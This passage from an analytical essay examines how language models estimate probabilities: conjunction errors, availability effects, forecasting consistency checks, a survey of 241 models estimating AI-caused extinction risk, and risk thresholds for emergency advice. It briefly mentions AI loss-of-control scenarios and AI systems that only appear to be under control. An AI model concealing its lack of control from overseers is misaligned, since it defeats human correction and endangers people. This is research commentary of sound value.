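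A model that refuses to pay Pascal's mugger is therefore not clearly making an error, even though its answer departs from expected value. It is much harder to defend treating a well-supported 1 in 100 chance of a disaster and a well-supported 1 in 100,000 chance of it as equally serious. A model that multiplies whatever numbers are in a prompt has the opposite weakness, because any user can invent a death toll large enough to dominate the calculation. A better test would present the same tiny probability and death toll twice, once from astronomers tracking an asteroid and once from an anonymous stranger. A sensible model would take the first warning seriously and ask for evidence for the second.

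## Detailed scenarios and memorable events in probability estimates

The gambles in those experiments came with stated odds, but people who ask a model about a war, a pandemic or a dam failure usually want it to estimate the probability. The wording of the request can distort that estimate. If the request describes the disaster in convincing detail, the model may make a conjunction error and rate the whole story as more probable than the bare event. If the request mentions a recent disaster, the model may overestimate the chance of another, as people do when they rely on availability.

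### From Linda to Bob

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, first gave the Linda problem to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and it consistently made the conjunction error. One of them described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that human feedback had corrected it, so they wrote a new problem about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in the corner of a café. They asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5 chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people.

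This is weak evidence about anything except GPT-3.5. The prompt asked for an answer without justification, and all 20 trials used the same wording. The error is also mild, because a woman reading in a café almost certainly likes to read, so the two probabilities are nearly equal.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether models had learned the conjunction rule or only the famous Linda problem. They generated hundreds of new conjunction problems and changed details that don't affect the logic. They then counted the problems each model solved only before the change and those it solved only after. If the detail makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. In one test, the prompt included the Linda problem as a worked example. Changing Linda's name to Bob in that example made every model worse at the new problem, including GPT-4o and Claude 3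 Opus.

Models did better when the added detail didn't suit the person. One problem described Kai, a community leader who is passionate about preserving his Pacific Islander heritage, and asked whether he was more likely to be a law enforcement worker or a law enforcement worker who also belongs to cultural preservation groups. The changed version replaced the groups with learning the ukulele. Models also did better on a problem about a singer's next tour when the singer was an unknown named Lauren rather than Taylor Swift. Both results suggest that models judged the options by how well they matched what the models knew about the person. The details of a disaster story usually fit together because the author chose them to be convincing.

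Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that models are not yet genuine reasoners goes further than the evidence. A model that applied the rule nine times out of ten and otherwise followed surface cues would fail the same tests, because they measure whether a change has any effect but not how often the model is right.

### Conjunction errors in 2026

Leading chat models now rarely give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested for this error with 50 items. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Across ten languages, the rate was 0.5% for Sonnet and 8.5% for Haiku.

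The result was very different for Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that picks from a fixed set of answers and gives a probability for each without writing any reasoning. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev the classic problem 500 times, and it was right every time. They then ran 500 trials of an edited version that still compared an occupation with the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. Jev was wrong every time, with an average confidence score of about 95%.

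The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, which differed in subject, wording, language and the plausibility of the added event. Jev chose the impossible answer in 54% of 15,000 responses, slightly worse than chance. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. Its accuracy was 52% when the single event was listed first and 40% when it was listed second. In two scenarios, accuracy was 0% in one order and 100% in the other.

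TypeSafe trained Jev's probabilities to be calibrated, but a model can be well calibrated across a large group of predictions and still be confidently wrong about one kind of question. The gap between Jev and the Claude models may come from Jev's lack of written reasoning or from the difference in tasks, since Jev had to pick the more probable statement and the others gave a number for each. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody has given the chat models Jev's 30 scenarios.

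### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

When a conjunction problem shows both statements together, a model may recognize it as an exam question. Staying consistent is harder when the two questions are asked separately. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test that does this with real forecasting questions.

They started with questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and with others that a model wrote from news articles. GPT-4o then turned these into linked questions. It could take a question about A and reword it, or write one about A not happening. It could also combine questions about A and B into "A and B", "A or B", or "B, if A happens". A model scored how relevant A and B were to each other, to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows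 by 40%. Another check discarded linked questions that did not have the intended logical relation. The forecaster then answered every question in a separate prompt.

The method doesn't require knowing what will happen, which makes it attractive for catastrophes, where waiting for the outcome is either impossible or pointless. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on events whose outcomes won't be known until 2028.

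Some researchers score a violation by imagining someone betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 5% chance and "A and B" an 8% chance. A ticket that pays $1 if A happens is then worth 5 cents to the forecaster, and one that pays $1 if both happen is worth 8 cents. A bettor buys the first ticket from the forecaster and sells the forecaster the second, gaining 3 cents before anything has happened.

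| What happens | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Bettor's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does not happen | $0 | $0 | 3 cents |
| A and B both happen | $1 | $1 | 3 cents |
| A happens without B | $1 | $0 | $1.03 |

The forecaster loses at least 3 cents on each pair of one-dollar tickets, whatever happens. If the forecasts were consistent, no combination of bets could guarantee a profit against the forecaster.

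The scoring rule in the paper is slightly more complicated, because prices move as the bettor trades. If the forecaster gives A the probability a and "A and B" a higher probability b, the guaranteed profit works out as

profit = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

This is zero when a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which is about what a bettor could earn from a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. They set the threshold above zero because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. The forecaster with 5% and 8% scores only 0.004 and passes.

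The slack is a serious problem for rare disasters. In the first section's example, a detailed story raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a forecaster gave the first figure for the pandemic and the second for the story, the guaranteed profit would be only 0.0008. If the forecast for "A and B" is below about 1%, the profit from this kind of error can never reach the cut-off, however small the forecast for A. A consistency test for catastrophes would have to use the ratio between the two forecasts, or set a far lower cut-off and average many runs to remove the noise.

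### Consistency and accuracy

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, so Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's consistency violations with its accuracy on questions whose answers were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

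The table gives results for six of the ten checks. Figures for questions from forecasting sites come before those for news questions. A correlation near 1 means forecasters who broke the rule more badly were also less accurate. The failure rates are for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024.

| What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation with inaccuracy | o1-mini's failures |
|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
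| Rewording the question changes nothing | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| "A or B" is possible, given A and B | 0.14 / −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| "A and B" is possible, given A and B | 0.68 / 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| A, times B if A happens, equals "A and B" | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 / 0.75 | 30% / 54% |

The checks involving conditional probabilities (the chance of B if A happens) tracked forecasting accuracy most closely. They tracked it better than the models' error rates on the MMLU exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with inaccuracy. Passing these checks and forecasting well both require some idea of how events depend on each other. However, the comparison used a fairly small set of forecasters, and the researchers acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

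The researchers tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. A program generated linked questions, collected the model's forecasts, and replaced them with the nearest consistent set. For example, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite would become about 45% and 55%. These corrections, repeated up to four times, made the model more consistent on the rule they targeted, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

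This is not very surprising. Moving an estimate from 50% to 45% can make two numbers add up, but it uses no new information about the event and doesn't address how the probability of A relates to that of "A and B". A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores perfectly on opposites and rewordings without knowing anything about the events. The experiments covered one small model and three of the ten rules, so correcting for all ten together might work better.

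Newer models still break the basic rule that the probabilities of success and failure should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 of them for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. For 14 models, the two added up to more than 100% on average, by 4 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's answers added up to 110%, Claude Opus 4.6's to 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 92%.

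Cho and Koshiyama add the probabilities a model gives for success and failure, subtract 100, and call a positive score optimism and a negative one pessimism. These labels are mistaken, because a model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. The score measures whether a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. This could matter a good deal for disasters, since an official who asks whether a dam will fail may get a more alarming answer than one who asks whether it will hold. However, the scenarios were everyday ones with reasonable probabilities between 20% and 80%, so they can't show whether the same thing happens when the probability is 1 in 10,000.

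### Disaster stories with several steps

Conjunction errors matter most when a forecast is a chain of events. Suppose a briefing describes a drought that ruins a country's harvest, then a ban on grain exports by its suppliers, food riots, the fall of the government and a civil war. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At least one step is therefore about twice as likely to fail as all five are to happen.

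Even if A is probable and B is probable, "A and B" may not be. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket will probably lose, but they won't all lose. The philosopher Henry Kyburg called the mistake of inferring that "A and B" is probable "conjunctivitis". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) includes this inference among its tests of how models handle words such as "probably" and "might". These tests are a useful addition to tests with numbers, because intelligence reports and news articles often express probabilities in words.

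Multiplying is only correct if each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. If an analyst judged each step on its own, the whole story could have any chance from zero to 80%. It is 80% if one cause, such as a weak government, either produces all five events or prevents them all. It could be zero because the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100% if they never overlap. The three-event rule in the table tests this kind of chain, and o1-mini broke it in 30% of cases for one set of questions and 54% for the other.

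A disaster can also be likely even when one particular story that ends in it is unlikely. Civil wars can start in other ways, so the 33% is a minimum for the chance of civil war. A forecaster who multiplies the steps of one detailed path and reports the result as the risk of the disaster will understate that risk.

A detail in a prompt can be evidence or part of the event being estimated, and models need to tell the two apart even when the wording is identical. A model that learns thieves have broken into a laboratory should raise its estimate of the probability of a pandemic. If it is instead asked for the probability of a pandemic that starts with such a break-in, its estimate should be lower than for a pandemic of any origin.

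Cho and Koshiyama's results suggest that models are still unreliable at using evidence. In 96 items, evidence pointing in one direction accumulated over several steps, so the probability should only have risen or only have fallen. The five models that almost never made conjunction errors moved their estimates the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. The rates do not measure how large the reversals were, and some may have been a few points of random variation. But a model can evidently check that the probability of "A and B" does not exceed that of A, which takes one comparison, without reliably weighing accumulating evidence, which takes several consistent judgements.

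### Adding a recent example

Availability is harder to test than the conjunction error because a model doesn't recall events as a person does. Researchers therefore put the memorable event in the prompt. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, did this in a benchmark of 30 biases, with 1,000 tests of each bias on 20 models. GPT-4o filled in templates to create business situations for managers in 25 industries. For availability, a model read about an event and estimated the probability of one outcome, choosing from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. In a separate prompt, it read the same question with a recent example of that outcome. The score is

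score = (estimate with example − estimate without) / larger of the two estimates

GPT-4o's average score for availability was 0.13, about what it would score if the example always moved its estimate from 70% to 80%. It scored much higher for framing, at 0.48, and for anchoring (being pulled towards a number mentioned earlier), at 0.60. Availability ranked seventeenth of the 30 biases by average score over all the models.

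These figures are weak evidence about how models judge rare disasters, because the smallest nonzero estimate a model could give was 10%. A model that raised its estimate of a risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 after reading about an accident would choose 0% both times and appear unbiased. A model that switched from 0% to 10% would get the maximum score of 1.

Suri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and human participants to choose between two phones. Phone B was cheaper and experts rated it slightly higher, but the boss's brother had bought one and it broke within a week. GPT-3.5 chose phone A in all 20 trials, and 14 of 20 people also chose it. One broken phone is very weak evidence about the reliability of a phone that has presumably sold in large numbers, so choosing phone A looks more like a real error than a modest shift in an estimate does.

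The largest of these studies is *The Bias is in the Details*, in which Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Psychologists helped to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. One availability scenario asked whether to take a flight after hearing about a plane crash. Averaged over all eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. For availability alone, it was much lower for most of the larger models:

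| Model | Biased answers, availability | Biased answers, all eight biases |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% | 54.4% |

Some of the answers counted as biased are sensible, so the range of 17.8% to 57.3% is not a range of error rates. In one of the paper's illustrations, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt. Electricians wear overalls to work far more often than therapists do, so the clothes are good evidence of who is who. But the paper counts picking the smartly dressed person as the therapist as bias, on the grounds that either is equally likely. In another illustration, it counts taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average as bias, though this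 may be ordinary caution.

The availability figures also have problems. The test included no version of the question without the story, so a model that would have advised against flying anyway also counts as biased. The smallest models may have been choosing almost at random. Models answered freely, and software inferred their choices from matching phrases and nearby positive or negative words, so it could misread an answer that discussed both options. More detailed prompts, some of which asked for objective and accurate answers, cut the average share of availability errors from 28% to about 13%.

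### When a recent example is evidence

A model that raises its estimate after reading about a recent case may be reasoning correctly. The more data the estimate already rests on, the less one new case should change it. If a new type of rocket has failed once in ten launches and the next launch fails, the estimated failure rate rises from 10% to 18% (two failures in eleven). If an older type has failed 100 times in 1,000 launches, another failure raises the rate only from 10% to 10.1%.

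Malberg and colleagues don't specify in their test how much is known about the event, so GPT-4o's shift could be too large, about right or too small. The flight scenario is a better test because aviation has a very long safety record, which one crash hardly changes. Most global catastrophes, like the new rocket, have few or no past cases to go on, so one near miss at a laboratory or a missile base can be important evidence. A model trained never to react to single examples would ignore it.

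The same objection applies to an experiment in which Cho and Koshiyama added either a favourable or an unfavourable sentence to a scenario. For a start-up, the favourable sentence gave the founder ten years of experience in the industry, and the unfavourable one said that the founder had never run a start-up. The gap between the resulting estimates averaged 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single sentence can therefore matter a lot, but experience plausibly affects whether a company succeeds, and nobody knows how large the gap should be.

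A fair test would use a vivid example that adds no new information. The prompt could give the full accident record, state that the record already includes last month's accident, and describe that accident vividly in only half of the trials. Any difference in the models' estimates between the two halves would then be an error. Models might well pass this test. When Cho and Koshiyama stated the rate in the prompt, such as a college accepting 25% of applicants, every model repeated the number exactly, though those prompts did not also include a vivid story.

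Comparing a model's estimates with real death rates tests availability more directly than adding an example to the prompt, because the model has to rely on its training text. The questions could follow those that Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students about which causes kill more people. Many models have probably memorized the best-known American death tables, so the questions should include less familiar causes and countries. If a model gave higher estimates for causes that are often in the news than for equally deadly causes that aren't, that would be much stronger evidence of availability than any shift after an added example.

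## What 241 models answer about human extinction from AI

Researchers can't check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against past deaths, but they can ask many models for one and see how closely the answers agree. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the chance of human extinction from AI (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Nine in ten gave a figure between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give.

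### The question and the answers

Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A headline that mentions only extinction leaves out part of the question, because a future in which billions of people live on under machines they can't control would also count. The question has no time limit, so a disaster in 2900 counts as much as one in 2030.

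Each model gave a probability between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as needed, and a 90% confidence range for it. It also chose the most likely cause from a list of four and explained its answer in up to 150 words. Kauk sent the prompt to each model at every available reasoning setting, from none to maximum, and repeated every request five times. The 3,330 requests cost about $35.

The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question.

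| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which makes the models look slightly more alike than they are, whereas each researcher answered once. Kauk's figures for the variation between a model's runs imply that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. It matters more that the 241 models are not independent, because many are versions of one another and different companies train their models on much the same text.

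Unlike the researchers' question, the models' prompt also described the four possible causes: malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI, accidents at careless organizations, and loss of control over AI. Its examples included engineered pathogens and AI systems that only appear to be under control. Reading these descriptions could raise a model's estimate, but Kauk used only one prompt, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The models chose loss of control 88% of the time and competitive pressure 10% of the time.

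### Dearer models and longer reasoning

More expensive models gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical analysis, a typical model's estimate is 7.0% if the model costs $0.03 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 13.2% if it costs $16. Kauk treats price as a rough measure of capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates.

The release dates give some reason to doubt this. Models improved greatly between May 2023, when the oldest in the sample came out, and November 2026, yet newer models did not give clearly higher estimates. Their estimates only varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for models released since 5 March 2026 and 5.5 points for earlier ones. Price may therefore reflect something else, such as differences in how companies train their large and small models.

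Longer reasoning hardly changed the best guess but raised the upper bound. The upper bound was 2.7 percentage points higher with maximum reasoning than with medium reasoning, and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. Kauk interprets this as the estimates accounting for more of the risk of a very bad outcome.

Nobody can tell whether the higher upper bounds are better, because nobody can observe the true probability of extinction. For epidemics, where outcomes are known, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models detected growth more precisely and then raised their upper estimates. The higher estimates improved the forecasts when an epidemic became unusually large, but made them worse in the more common cases where it did not. Scoring the forecasts at a single threshold hid this problem and made the more capable models look better.

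### Where the agreement may come from

The models may mostly be repeating published figures. Their training text probably includes the survey, news reports about it and other well-known estimates, such as the 10% risk from AI over the following century that the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice*. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters.

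That 18% is a poor measure of how often models repeat published estimates. Kauk counted words, so an explanation that mentioned safety researchers would count even if it cited no estimate. A model can also repeat a figure without saying where it came from. But models that simply repeated the survey's median for this question would have answered 5%. The models' median is closer to Ord's estimate or to a blend of many sources, and 10% is also a convenient round number for an unlikely but serious event.

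Post-training may also have made the models' answers more alike. Raters may prefer measured replies on disputed subjects, and a figure near 10% avoids both dismissing the danger and predicting doom. Kauk tested only models tuned for chat, instructions or reasoning. Asking base models the same question would help test this explanation. If their predicted answers ranged from 0% to 70%, as the researchers' answers did, post-training would be the likely cause of the agreement. Instruction tuning similarly made Llama 3's donations much more consistent.

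Kauk also says the models might be exercising some judgement, because they are beginning to understand what they can do, but stresses that the results do not show this. Even perfect self-knowledge would be of limited use here, because the question is mostly about AI systems that don't exist yet and how companies and governments will handle them.

A judgement should also change with the evidence. A researcher could tell a model that every country had halted the training of larger AI systems for 50 years, or that a leading company had lost control of one for a week, and see how much its estimate changed. If the estimate stayed near 10% in both cases, the model would probably be reciting a number.

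These explanations can all be partly true, but under none of them does the number of models make the answers much stronger evidence. If 241 answers derive from the same few published estimates, they add little evidence beyond those estimates. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets "about 10%" from each could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. Kauk warns that AI systems may in this way give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

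### Questions that could reveal scope neglect

Kauk asked about only one outcome, in one wording, so an estimate of 10% can't show whether the models neglect scope. The study can't show probability neglect either, because the models had nothing to decide.

Varying the death toll would test for scope neglect. Each model could estimate, in separate conversations, the chance that AI will kill at least a million people, at least a tenth of humanity, or everyone. Anything that kills everyone also kills a million people, so the estimates should never rise with the death toll. A model that answered about 10% each time would probably be responding to the idea of an AI disaster and not to the death toll. The question would have to leave out disempowerment, which can happen without killing anyone.

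Varying the period would be just as easy. A steady risk that adds up to 10% over a century is about 1% per decade and 0.1% per year. The risk from AI may well be uneven, but a model's answers of 10% for both the next year and all of the future would imply that nearly all the risk falls within that first year.

Researchers could also ask about each cause separately. A disaster has only one primary cause, so the estimates for Kauk's four causes, plus an estimate for all other causes, should add up to the estimate for AI as a whole. If a model gave 8%, 5%, 4%, 2% and 1% in separate conversations, the total would be 20%, twice the usual answer to the general question. Consistency checks on ordinary forecasts use the same principle.

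The AI researchers failed a test of this kind. The survey had three versions of the question, and each researcher saw only one.

| What AI advances would cause | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Disasters in which humans can't control AI are a subset of the disasters AI could cause, so they can't be more probable. Yet their median estimate was twice the median for all AI disasters. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap in the means, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. This looks like the conjunction error that professional analysts made about Poland.

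The 100-year limit left the median unchanged. This could be scope neglect, or the researchers may think that a disaster will come within a century if it comes at all. Giving Kauk's models all three versions would show whether they make the same error about loss of control, the cause they nearly always chose.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The researchers in the survey answered quickly, among many other questions. A 2022 tournament gave 169 people much longer to think. They were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. The overall medians in the table come from the Forecasting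 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups gave extinction a lower probability than a catastrophe, as they should. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI also rose steeply with the period, from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. But they could compare the three dates, so this doesn't show how they would have answered about one date alone.

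These figures are not directly comparable with the models' 10%. The tournament's forecasts ran only to 2100 and counted only extinction or a fall in the world's population below 5,000, which excludes most kinds of disempowerment. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap between the two groups. In a later survey, participants assumed that AI able to replace all human labour, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts put it at 6%. Before making it, the same superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and the same experts at 2%.

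The superforecasters' record does not settle who is right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The experts were also not a typical sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. Just over half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who took the subject most seriously.

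Some forecasts were plainly too low. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 participants gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. This is an extreme case of rounding a small chance down, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each disaster.

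The medians dropped to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers. The usual summary, a drop of six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million), is only slightly exaggerated.

But the follow-up introduced the "1 in X" format and examples with tiny odds together, so it doesn't show that the format alone caused the fall. The examples may also have lowered the answers, just as asking for a percentage may suggest a number between 1 and 99. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask for percentages with the same rare examples, giving lightning as about 0.0003%, and ask for "1 in X" odds with common examples, such as a die landing on five.

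Some people may also have misunderstood the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think a larger X in "1 in X" means a larger risk, for instance that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Anyone who made that mistake and wanted to express serious concern would have written a very large number.

The lower estimates are not obviously better. They make human extinction by 2100 less likely than a random newborn becoming president, which is hard to defend when nuclear war has been possible for decades. Most people have probably never estimated the probability of extinction. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually ignore very unlikely events but exaggerate their probability once someone asks about them. If so, asking the question partly creates the estimate, and the question's format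 may determine how large the estimate is.

It is unclear how far this applies to the AI researchers. The institute used the second format only with the public, and one of its employees guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result did not come from large numbers of people who already worried about AI choosing to answer. It does less to rule out an effect of the format, because people without a considered view are the most likely to take their number from the way a question is asked.

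The models in Kauk's study could give answers as small as 0.0000001, but a request for a number between 0 and 1 includes no reminder of how small real risks can be. It would be easy to repeat the study, giving the odds of death by lightning for comparison and asking for answers as "1 in X". If the median fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, most of the models' agreement on 10% would come from the format and not from a stable view about AI.

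### Panels of models and panels of experts

Estimates of extinction risk can't yet be checked against an outcome. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) chose risks for which they had something to compare estimates with. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons independently, read an anonymous summary of everyone's views, and then revise their estimates. Their panels had five roles, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the same model.

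In one test, the panels predicted how often various AI agents had succeeded at computer security tasks, given the results of other agents. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed the true success rates by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for a guess equal to the other agents' average. The models hadn't just memorized the results, because on the one benchmark old enough to be in their training text, their errors were about three to four times as large when they recalled the rates without context.

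The panels also repeated studies in which human experts had estimated cyber risks. In one study, the experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. Two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points, so it differed from the second by at least 11.6. Human experts' estimates are useful for comparison, but they can't be treated as the correct answers.

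Agreement was weaker for quantities without an upper limit. In a study of ransomware, the median human estimate of the number of criminal groups using the most capable AI was 30, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. The two models' long-range predictions about melting ice sheets also diverged, and their median estimates of sea-level rise by 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. Predicting human extinction requires extrapolating even further, so the good results on security tasks lend little support to a figure of 10%. None of the tests involved probabilities near 1 in 100,000.

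One question in the ransomware study shows how a panel can agree on a mistake. The briefing stated that 30% of victims paid and that they paid $550,000 on average. The experts took the question to be about the amount paid when a victim pays. Four of the five roles in each model panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every role started within 6% of $550,000.

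Under the original wording, one role in the Claude panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing that the others were far lower. On the study's questions, discussion also reduced the differences between roles played by one model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but left the differences between models almost unchanged. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first answers and from the disagreement between different models. For extinction, even disagreement between models may be a poor guide to uncertainty, because models that have learned the same published estimates will agree however uncertain those estimates are.

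## Advice on emergencies, money and war

Turning an estimate of a danger into advice requires deciding how likely the danger must be before it is worth acting. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly and how bad it would be to miss a real disaster. Researchers have tested how models make this choice in questions about sick patients, investments, border disputes and everyday moral problems.

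### How likely is likely enough

Take a patient who may or may not need emergency care. Let p be the probability that they do, F the cost of a false alarm (sending a patient who doesn't need it) and M the cost of a miss (keeping home a patient who does). If correct decisions cost nothing, the two options have these expected costs:

sending the patient = (1 − p) × F

not sending the patient = p × M

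Sending the patient is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), so the patient should go whenever the probability is above 1%.

| How many times worse a miss is | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|
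| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 99,999 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

The same formula shows how scope neglect would distort advice about a disaster. Suppose an engineer can lower the water behind a weak dam, and doing so needlessly would be as bad as one death. If the dam's failure would kill 99 people, the engineer should act once the chance of failure passes 1%. If it would kill 9,999, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. A model that recommended waiting for 1% in both cases would be ignoring the difference in the number of deaths.

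Evacuation is different because a needless evacuation does more harm when more people have to leave. If that harm and the harm from failing to evacuate both grow in proportion to the population, the probability of disaster that justifies evacuating stays the same. A model is then right to give the same advice to a village and a city that face the same probability.

### Emergency patients and the cost of a miss

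Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, applied this formula to an earlier result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, failed to send patients to hospital in more than half of clear emergencies. It told patients with conditions such as diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within hours, to see a doctor in the next day or two. Yamin and colleagues asked whether the service had failed to recognize the emergencies or whether its threshold for sending patients to hospital was too high.

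They reused the earlier study's patient descriptions, which physicians had written and graded. The main analysis covers 576 descriptions, 64 of them emergencies. Each case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies come from only four medical cases. A second analysis used 1,248 descriptions and counted borderline patients as emergencies too.

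The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three levels of reasoning each. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient needed emergency care. In another, it answered yes or no to whether the patient should go. Comparing the two answers over many patients shows roughly how high the probability must be before the model sends a patient, and so how much worse it treats a miss than a false alarm. A model that starts sending patients at 20% treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm.

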